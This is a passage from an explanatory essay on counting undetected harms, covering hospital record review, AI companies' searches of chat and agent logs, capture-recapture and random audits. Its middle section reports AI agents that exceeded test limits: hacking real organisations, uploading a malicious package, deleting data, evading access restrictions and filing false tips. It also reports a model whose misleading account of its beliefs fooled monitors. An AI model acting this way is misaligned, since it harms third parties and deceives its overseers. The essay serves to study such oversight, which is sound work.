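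Reviewers can also disagree about the same record. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) cites values from 0.34 to 0.89 for the Global Trigger Tool, with a mean of 0.65. If two reviewers each find harm in 30 of 100 records, they disagree on roughly 15 of the 100 at a kappa of 0.65, and on roughly 28 at 0.34.

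The number of harms found also depends on how the records are reviewed. In a Swedish study, *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, two teams reviewed the same 350 orthopaedic admissions, one using the Global Trigger Tool and the other an older method from Harvard. Together they found 160 harms. Eggenschwiler and colleagues list the trigger tool's rate in this study as 39.1 harms per 100 admissions, or about 137 harms. The trigger tool team therefore missed at least 23 harms that the other team found.

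Results vary even more between studies. Eggenschwiler and colleagues reviewed 54 trigger-tool studies and calculated an average of 30 harms per 100 admissions, but individual results ranged from 2.5 to 140. (The rate can exceed 100 because one patient can suffer several harms.) Some of this variation reflects real differences between patients. For example, studies of older patients found more harms.

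Some of the difference between studies probably comes from the reviewers' experience. Studies with inexperienced reviewers found 12.4 harms per 100 admissions, compared with 40.9 for those with experienced reviewers. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, and half of all the studies didn't report the reviewers' experience. But if experience accounts for even part of the gap, a hospital could seem to become more dangerous simply because its reviewers got better at finding harm. Hospitals that look harder for harm can also seem worse than their neighbours.

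Griffin and Resar therefore advise each hospital to keep the same reviewers as far as possible and track its own rate over time. They also warn that small samples can vary widely. At the rate Classen and colleagues found, about 49 harms per 100 admissions, a monthly sample of 20 records would contain about 10 harms on average. One month's sample could contain five harms and the next 15 by chance alone, so a hospital needs many months of data to see whether care has become safer.

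### What staff reports add

Staff reports are a poor way to measure how often harm occurs, but they can reveal dangers that a record review would miss. Suppose two drugs come in nearly identical vials. A nurse picks up the wrong one but notices before injecting it. The trigger tool wouldn't count this near miss because nobody was hurt, and the patient's record might not mention it. If the nurse reports it, the hospital can store the two drugs in different places before someone else makes the same mistake.

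If a nurse did inject the wrong drug, the record might show the patient's reaction and treatment, but it probably wouldn't include the similar vials. The nurse could report the mistake the same day, whereas a trigger-tool review would happen more than a month later and probably wouldn't have that patient in its random sample.

Staff can also report problems that nobody thought to put on a list of clues, such as a fault in a new infusion pump. Pierdevara and colleagues note that studies comparing staff reports with record reviews have found very little overlap between the harms the two methods detect. A hospital that replaced its staff reports with a trigger tool would therefore find many more harms, but it could miss some that staff would have reported.

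## What do AI companies find when they search their own records?

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents usually store what these systems write and do, and they can use software to search millions of these records. By comparison, a hospital that follows the Global Trigger Tool reviews about 20 patient records a month.

### From a conversation to a statistic

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for cases where Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Suppose a man tells Claude that his colleagues are spying on him, and Claude agrees. His conversation would go through four steps:

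1. A small language model discards conversations that clearly don't matter, such as routine programming. It keeps this one.
2. A stronger model reads the conversation and rates the danger as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion counts as severe.
3. The stronger model writes a short description of how Claude and the user behaved.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The researchers learn that Claude told many users they were right about being watched, but they don't see what this man wrote.

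At some companies, a person does part of the reviewing. Hospitals and airlines search their records in similar stages:

| Stage | AI company | Hospital | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A small model picks out a conversation | A reviewer sees an order for vitamin K | Software finds a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute |
| Review | A stronger model or a person reads it | Nurses read the notes and a physician confirms the harm | Analysts check that the event is real |
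| Combine | Rates, and summaries of groups of conversations | Harms per 100 admissions | Events by airport or aircraft type, without pilots' names |

The airline's limit is a number, so two analysts with the same recording will get the same result. A language model follows written instructions, and a newer model may apply them differently. A company's count could therefore change when it upgrades the model that reads users' conversations, even if the conversations stay the same.

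Doctors order vitamin K because something has gone wrong, so a patient's record often shows the harm itself, whereas a chat log usually shows only a possible cause. If the man confronts his colleagues and loses his job, the log won't show it unless he comes back and tells Claude.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are unsafe, and a classifier (software that sorts conversations into categories) catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the safe ones, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It calls positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

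### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated the same percentage for users who show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

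OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. This is lower than the share of users because most people in distress write about other things too. If someone sends 100 messages in a week and mentions suicide in one of them, they count toward the share of users, but only one of their 100 messages counts toward the share of messages.

OpenAI described these figures as initial estimates that might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. It said future measurements might not be comparable with these, and it gave no margin of error. If its software wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, those false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%. The software may also miss people who never say outright what they are planning. OpenAI later wrote, on a page about ChatGPT's safety, that signs of risk can be spread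 across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. It has also admitted that a classifier meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

The 0.15% describes users' state, and many of these users may have received good replies. OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in these conversations by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate itself. Falls from 10% to 3.5% and from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this figure how many bad replies remained.

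OpenAI published results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, in which 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, up from 77%. It chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies to users in distress agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so human judgment doesn't fully settle which replies are bad.

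### How often Claude might mislead its users

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, took their 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The stronger model's ratings gave these rates:

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 760 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% | 480 |
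| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 180 |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in acute crisis | About 0.3% | About 3,000 |

The researchers also looked for actual distortion in conversations with a moderate rating, so the 480 aren't simply a subset of the 760. Severe cases in which Claude might take over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer than those involving beliefs, but each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

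Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed, then acted on them. Others had sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the first rate in the table would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

The danger varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate would fall if many more programmers started using Claude, even if Claude treated everyone else as before.

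The researchers checked both models against human ratings. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so at least one in ten never reached the stronger model. The stronger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. If less than 5% of the test conversations were severe, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would also score above 95%, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe".

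Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. Complaints would be an even worse guide, because users may be pleased with an answer that confirms their suspicions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

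The share of such conversations among those with user ratings also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released new models that month, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they caused the increase. Different people may have started submitting ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Like aircraft, AI agents leave logs. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

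In these tests, Claude had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional network. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic explains what the models did with it:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
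- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.

The three incidents took place in six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. But these models had instructions to hack and ran without their usual safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

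The first search had missed some tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe.

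Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search would catch others. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The people who designed this search also already knew what the four looked like.

Matias and Zhang write that similar cases soon emerged at other firms, which had "not been previously discovered or disclosed". These could include incidents the firms already knew about but hadn't disclosed, which wouldn't show that a search had found anything new. In September, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

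The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking test on Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is far higher than one in 23,500, but the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it counted actions that Anthropic's first search might not have treated as break-ins. Anthropic called the test conditions "deliberately permissive" (KRDO, 2026).

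### The visa forms and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents, which Claude caused during tests and work inside the company. They fall into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
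- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on which pages it could open.

On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there to say it might have information. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

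*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. One dated from May and the other 19 from August. The department hadn't processed any of them.

The police and the State Department therefore already had records of what Claude had sent. But a false tip or an incomplete form doesn't reveal who or what wrote it, and Anthropic's disclosure supplied the missing link to AI. Anthropic, in turn, took weeks or months to discover what its own models had done:

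| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 7 months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins found in July | April | Late July | 3 months |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 4 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 10 weeks |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 1–2 months |

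Anthropic says the cases it has found so far in the four groups had minimal impact, and it considers them much less severe than the break-ins. They therefore don't contradict its search of 481 million transcripts, in which it reported finding no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. But a search for the worst incidents gives little idea of how many minor ones there are.

Detection can be faster because the logs exist as soon as an agent acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

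### What the logs leave out

Some harmful conversations look ordinary. A classifier that looks for suicidal thoughts or delusions would miss the wrong dose in the painkiller case. To catch the error, the reviewing model would have to identify the right dose, and if it resembles the chatbot, it may make the same mistake.

Monitors can also be misled by a model's explanation of its actions. During its attack on PyPI, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the old logs, those that read the model's reasoning missed this incident because they treated this claim as true, but they caught the other incidents.

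This weakness matters for the very low rates that companies publish, because a monitor that classifies a dishonest explanation as honest would leave that case out of the count. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, or two per million, and no long-term strategic deception.

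People can also misread a complete log. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 mostly carried on. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's account of its beliefs.

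A company can search only the records it has and thinks to include. Users delete conversations, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't store theirs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found these conversations had run without its filters for bioweapons content. Anthropic's risk report in February hadn't considered the platforms where they took place. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

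Models that anyone can download are an even larger gap. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had found and disrupted hacking operations by criminals, suspected state-backed groups and political activists who were using Claude. Developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models in this way. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to the next) and adapt its strategy as it spread.

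### Why outsiders can't check the counts

Privacy is the main argument against letting outsiders read users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would object if a company gave these conversations to researchers or regulators. Sharma and colleagues viewed user data only with permission and otherwise relied on ratings and group summaries. They published the instructions they gave the models, so outsiders can repeat the method on other conversations. But outsiders cannot check whether 0.076% is correct for the original 1.5 million conversations.

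The privacy argument is weaker for test logs, because the tests didn't involve customers' conversations. Anthropic instead says it is withholding details of the October cases because they could expose weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems, and because those organisations asked not to be named. It did release the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack on PyPI.

A letter to Anthropic from critics in Congress, posted on Representative Casar's website, complains that the company refused to provide information lawmakers had requested. It also notes that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The timing supports this criticism, but the visa forms and the police tip weaken it somewhat. Anthropic reported those before the recipients had complained, though only after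 a long delay.

Companies also decide for themselves what to count. Matias and Zhang argue that company disclosures will be unreliable until there are common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. Given the same logs, one company could count the 20 visa applications as 20 incidents, another could count them as one, and a third could leave them out because the State Department never processed them.

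Companies could protect privacy and still allow a check by giving an independent investigator confidential access. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from before and after the four break-ins. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. An auditor with similar access to users' conversations could read a random sample of the ones the software hadn't flagged to estimate how many harms it had missed.

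## How can missed events be counted from overlapping lists and random checks?

An auditor with access to a company's records can sample them at random, but nobody can do the same for all the AI harms in the world. If two groups have each compiled an incomplete list of harms, however, the overlap between the lists can help estimate how many harms both groups missed. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture.

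The name comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them and release them. If 30% of the fish in a later catch have tags, the biologists infer that they tagged about 30% of all the fish in the lake.

### Two lists of the same harms

Suppose database A contains 60 harms and database B, whose editors work separately, contains 40. Twelve harms appear in both, so A includes 12 of B's 40 harms, or 30%. If A includes 30% of all harms, its 60 entries are 30% of the total, which must be 200. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m of them, the total N follows from:

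n₁ / N = m / n₂, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not in A | 28 | 112 (estimated) | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two databases contain 88 different harms (60 + 40 − 12), so they have missed an estimated 112.

The formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. It gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero, as it may have been in the hospital study that stated no overlap between its three methods. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

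N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

Either way, the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% interval around Chapman's figure runs from about 117 to 265, so the databases could have missed between 30 and 180 harms.

### Why AI databases break the assumptions

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) derives the formula by assuming that every member of the population is equally likely to be captured. AI harms clearly aren't. Suppose 1,000 harms occur, and each of two databases independently picks up half of the dramatic ones but only a tenth of the quiet ones:

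| Kind of harm | True number | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Quiet | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| All together | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 58 | 559 |

An analyst who pools all the harms gets an estimate of 559, because dramatic harms fill most of the overlap and make both databases look more complete than they are. Estimating each kind of harm separately and adding the results gives the right total. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a similar approach, dividing deadly incidents by period or region before estimating how many are missing from every reporting system. But dividing events this way works only if the analyst knows which features make an event likely to be recorded.

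The lists also have to be independent, meaning that a harm in one list is no more likely than any other harm to appear in the other. Popchanovska and colleagues note that the three main public databases of AI harms all draw on news reports. All three are more likely to include a story that appears in a major newspaper. If shared sources raised the overlap in the first example from 12 to 24, the estimate would drop from 200 to 100, even though neither database had become more complete.

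Comparing two databases built from news can at best show how many of the covered harms they missed, so the estimate leaves out harms that no news outlet would cover. If there were 5,000 of these in addition to the 1,000 harms in the table, every count in the databases would stay the same and the estimate would still be 559.

The error can be large, as with chatbot conversations about self-harm. For 2025, the AI Incident Database listed six individual cases and the OECD monitor listed three. Chapman's formula gives a total between 6 and 27, depending on how many cases appear in both, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million harmful conversations.

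Poor matching pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Calculating an overlap requires deciding which entries describe the same event. To do this for three databases, Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared a news article or an AI Incident Database identifier, then had an AI model compare records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart. They told the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge "erases an incident".

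That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but each match it misses makes the measured overlap too small. If 4 of the 12 shared harms went unmatched, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

Researchers can also lose the overlap between lists when they clean their data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* attributes each of its 1,331 child-related incidents to only one of three databases. Capture-recapture would require a record of every database in which each incident appeared.

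No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. Given these problems, an estimate from the existing news databases would probably be far too low, and its narrow interval could make it look more reliable than it was.

### What a third list adds

A list from a different kind of source would help more than another news database. Road safety researchers, for example, can compare police records with medical ones. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a French study of 59,714 casualties, of which the police had recorded only 37.7%.

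Suppose a researcher studying AI harms compiles a third list, C, of 50 harms from court records. Eleven of them also appear in database A or B. The researcher can treat the two databases as a single list of 88 harms and compare it with C:

N = 88 × 50 / 11 = 400

That is twice the estimate from A and B alone. If there were 400 harms, independent lists of 60 and 40 would share only about 6. A and B share 12, which suggests that they tend to pick up the same cases. Nobody could have detected this from the data without C.

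With three lists, an event can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the researcher can count seven of them. The missing one is the number of events on no list. These seven counts show how strongly each pair of lists is linked among the events on the remaining list. If the link between two lists is equally strong among events that the remaining list missed, the researcher can calculate the missing number:

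events on no list = (all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Here "only A and B" means events on those two lists but not on C. The assumption behind the formula concerns the events that nobody recorded, so the seven counts can't test it. A different assumption could fit the counts just as well and give a very different total. Adding lists allows more complicated models but doesn't remove this problem.

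Court records wouldn't be fully independent of the news either, because lawsuits attract journalists. Harms on list C would be more likely than others to appear in A or B, so 400 would be too low. Harms that lead to neither a lawsuit nor a news story would still be missing.

The OECD has said it plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and open submissions to its monitor. If it labels each entry's source, researchers could use these as separate lists.

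### A test on AI agents' logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture-recapture to a smaller problem. An AI agent's log can be incomplete because a program that forwards its entries crashes, and Theodoro asked whether the remaining records could show how many actions were missing.

Each test run replayed 24 recorded sessions of AI agents at work, with between 316 and 353 actions in total. A central program recorded every action, so Theodoro knew the right answer. The estimate used only three incomplete records:

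- a log from the agents' side
- a log from the system that received their commands
- the final state of the data, along with any messages the agents had sent

In the main test, Theodoro shut down both logs' forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds. The final state had different gaps, since it showed no trace of a customer record that an agent had created and later deleted. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions, or about 23, were missing from both logs and the final state.

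The calculation treated the two logs as one list and the final state as the other, as in the example with court records. The typical error was about four actions, and the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly around when the laptop running the tests went to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.

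When the calculation used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. The estimate was low because both logs had lost the same actions in the same outage, and their remaining entries matched closely. Estimates from two incident databases have the same weakness, because both databases can miss a harm that no newspaper covers.

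Adding a different kind of record doesn't always work. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true value in only 19% of trials, but it was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning. Theodoro recommends checking how a system creates and loses its records before trusting the estimate.

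### Reading a random sample of the rest

Capture-recapture is difficult because some events are more likely than others to be on a list. Someone who holds all the records can avoid this problem by choosing some at random, so that each record has the same chance of being selected.

Suppose a company's software leaves a million conversations unflagged. Auditors read 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 2 harmful ones. That is 0.1% of the sample, which implies about 1,000 harmful conversations among the million. Because the auditors found only two, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 120 to 3,600.

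Even if the auditors found no harms in the sample, the software could still have missed some. If a share p of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so when a sample contains no harmful conversations, the 95% upper limit for the true share is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For a sample of 2,000, the limit is 0.15%, or about 1,500 missed harms. To lower the limit to 100, the auditors would have to read 30,000 conversations and find no harms.

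Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly judged one in 1,000 safe conversations to be harmful, they would report about two false harms in a sample of 2,000, even if the software had missed none. Having several people check each apparent harm is therefore worthwhile, especially when there are so few.

A partial check that isn't random is much harder to interpret. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. If OpenAI had chosen that 20% at random, it could estimate the total as five times the number of problems found. If it had chosen the riskiest samples, that estimate would be too high.

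Rafe and Das used a random check on a very large set of records. They wanted to know how many of the 5,018,079 crash reports that Texas police wrote from 2017 to 2025 mentioned that someone involved was pregnant:

1. A search for words such as "pregnant" and "trimester" flagged 6,840 reports.
2. An AI model read all of these and confirmed 5,333. Many of the others used "expecting" in its ordinary sense, as when a driver was expecting traffic to stop.
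3. The model also read 499,306 reports chosen at random from those the search hadn't flagged, and picked out 45.
4. People read 42 of the 45 and confirmed 14.

About a third of the 45 were therefore real. Since the model had processed about a tenth of the unflagged reports, Rafe and Das estimated that the word search had missed roughly 148 statewide. After allowing for the model's errors, they put the total at 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

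This method relies on the AI model to recognise pregnancies that the word search missed. To check the model, people read 1,446 of the unflagged reports, including all 546 that it had given at least a 10% chance of describing a pregnancy. They found no missed pregnancies, though they couldn't decide about one report. They learned more by concentrating on the doubtful cases than they would have by reading the same number of reports at random.

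The narrow interval applies only to pregnancies that police officers wrote down. Rafe and Das calculated from birth statistics that the reports mentioned only 2.6% to 3.1% of the pregnant drivers expected in a given year. Officers were much more likely to record a pregnancy if the driver was injured. A random check of chatbot conversations can likewise find only what someone wrote down.

### Correcting for false alarms

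A company may want to estimate the number of harmful conversations from its software's flags alone. For this it needs to know the software's sensitivity and also its specificity, the share of safe conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flags are a mixture of real harms and false alarms:

share flagged = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

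true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the software flags 0.5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.7%. The true share of harmful conversations is then (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.997 − 1), or about 0.25%. Out of a million conversations, the software flags about 3,000 safe ones and about 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful ones.

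The result changes greatly with small differences in specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 70% | 99.7% | 0.29% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0.22% |

At a specificity of 99.5%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 99.4%, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one input must be wrong. By comparison, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% hardly changes the estimate.

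Specificity matters so much because nearly all the conversations are safe. An error of 0.2 percentage points in specificity adds or removes about 2,000 false alarms per million conversations, almost as many as there are harms. The same error in sensitivity would change the number of harms detected by only about five.

Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough. If a company tests its software on 1,000 conversations known to be safe and the software flags three, the best estimate of specificity is 99.7%. But the 95% interval runs from about 99.1% to 99.9%, so the true share of harmful conversations could be between zero and about 0.55%, even if the company knows the sensitivity exactly.

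Rafe and Das avoided this problem by applying the formula only to the 6,840 reports that the word search flagged. About 78% of those really mentioned a pregnancy, so a small error in specificity made little difference. Across all 5 million reports, a specificity of 99.9% would have produced about 5,000 false alarms, almost as many as the real cases.

An AI company could likewise check its flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose its software flags 5,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged ones, chosen at random, and confirm harm in 200, which implies 2,000 harms among the 5,000. They also read 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and find five harms, which implies about 500 more. The estimated total is about 2,500, or 0.25% of all conversations. The company doesn't need to know the software's specificity in advance to make this estimate.

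The number of missed harms is still uncertain, at roughly 160 to 1,160, but an error in that number can no longer remove the 2,000 detected harms from the estimate. The reviewers had to read 10,500 conversations, and most of that reading went into finding five harms.

### Planting cases with a known answer

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images contain a fake threat. The software reveals the test if the screener reports the threat, and records a miss if the screener lets the bag through.

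Since the airport knows how many threats it planted, it can directly calculate the share that screeners detect. If screeners detect 90 of 100 planted guns and also find 45 real ones, the airport might estimate that passengers brought 50 guns (45 / 0.9) and that screeners missed five.

An AI company could do the same by slipping transcripts with known harmful replies into the conversations it monitors. This would test the whole process, from the small model that discards most conversations to the people who review the rest. It would also take much less reading than a random check. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, auditors would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 real cases, but the company could plant 100 in an afternoon.

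The main objection is that planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. A library of X-ray images contains a limited number of weapons, which screeners may come to recognise. Smugglers also try to hide their weapons, while the software may place a planted one in plain view. If screeners catch 90% of planted guns but only 60% of real ones, the 45 real guns they found were out of 75, and they missed 30 instead of five.

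Frequent tests can also change what they measure. In experiments, people who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Planted threats make targets more common, which may keep screeners alert, so the measured sensitivity may not apply at an airport that runs fewer tests.

To test an AI monitor, a company could write the planted transcripts itself or have a model generate them. Either way, the transcripts might state the danger more plainly than real conversations do, and the monitor might pick up on their artificial style. Real cases that came to light through other routes, such as a complaint or a lawsuit, would make a harder test, though they are probably more severe than average.

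Real cases can be much harder to detect than planted ones, as the breach of Hugging Face shows. According to *Deviant Machines*, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets, such as access keys, that the company later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding. If Hugging Face had tested that scan by planting keys in plain text, the scan might have found nearly all of them.

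## What can population data show when single cases cannot be identified?

A random check finds missed harms only if the person who reads a record can tell that it describes one. When no single case looks unusual, researchers can still compare the total with the number they would expect without the suspected cause:

excess = observed cases − expected cases

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists estimated the number of extra deaths without needing to know who had been infected. They subtracted the number of deaths they expected, based on earlier years, from the total number that occurred. This method doesn't identify which deaths were the extra ones.

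### The heart attacks behind Vioxx

Merck sold the arthritis drug rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. The drug raised the risk of a heart attack, but many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on the drug, and one a year would have a heart attack without it. If the drug raises the risk by 50%, the doctor sees three heart attacks in two years instead of two, and has no reason to suspect the drug. Among a million such patients, the same increase causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

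Doctors had linked thalidomide to birth defects from individual cases because the defects were rare and distinctive. To link rofecoxib to heart attacks, researchers had to compare groups of patients. *VIGOR*, a Merck trial, gave 8,076 patients either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, and the rofecoxib group had more heart attacks. But *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review article, points out that the trial had no placebo group. It therefore couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, and Merck argued that naproxen was protective.

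David Graham, a scientist at the US drug regulator (the FDA), searched patient records from the health provider Kaiser Permanente. The records covered 1.39 million people, of whom 26,748 took Vioxx and 40,405 took its competitor Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on a high dose of Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on a low dose. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group also found a higher risk.

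In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told the US Senate that the Kaiser results implied nearly 28,000 excess cases nationwide, and that the risks in Merck's own trials implied 88,000 to 139,000. He compared the higher range to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, asking the senators to ignore that heart attacks are less often fatal than crashes. The highest estimate is about five times the lowest because the estimates use risks from different studies.

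### When an excess is too small to see

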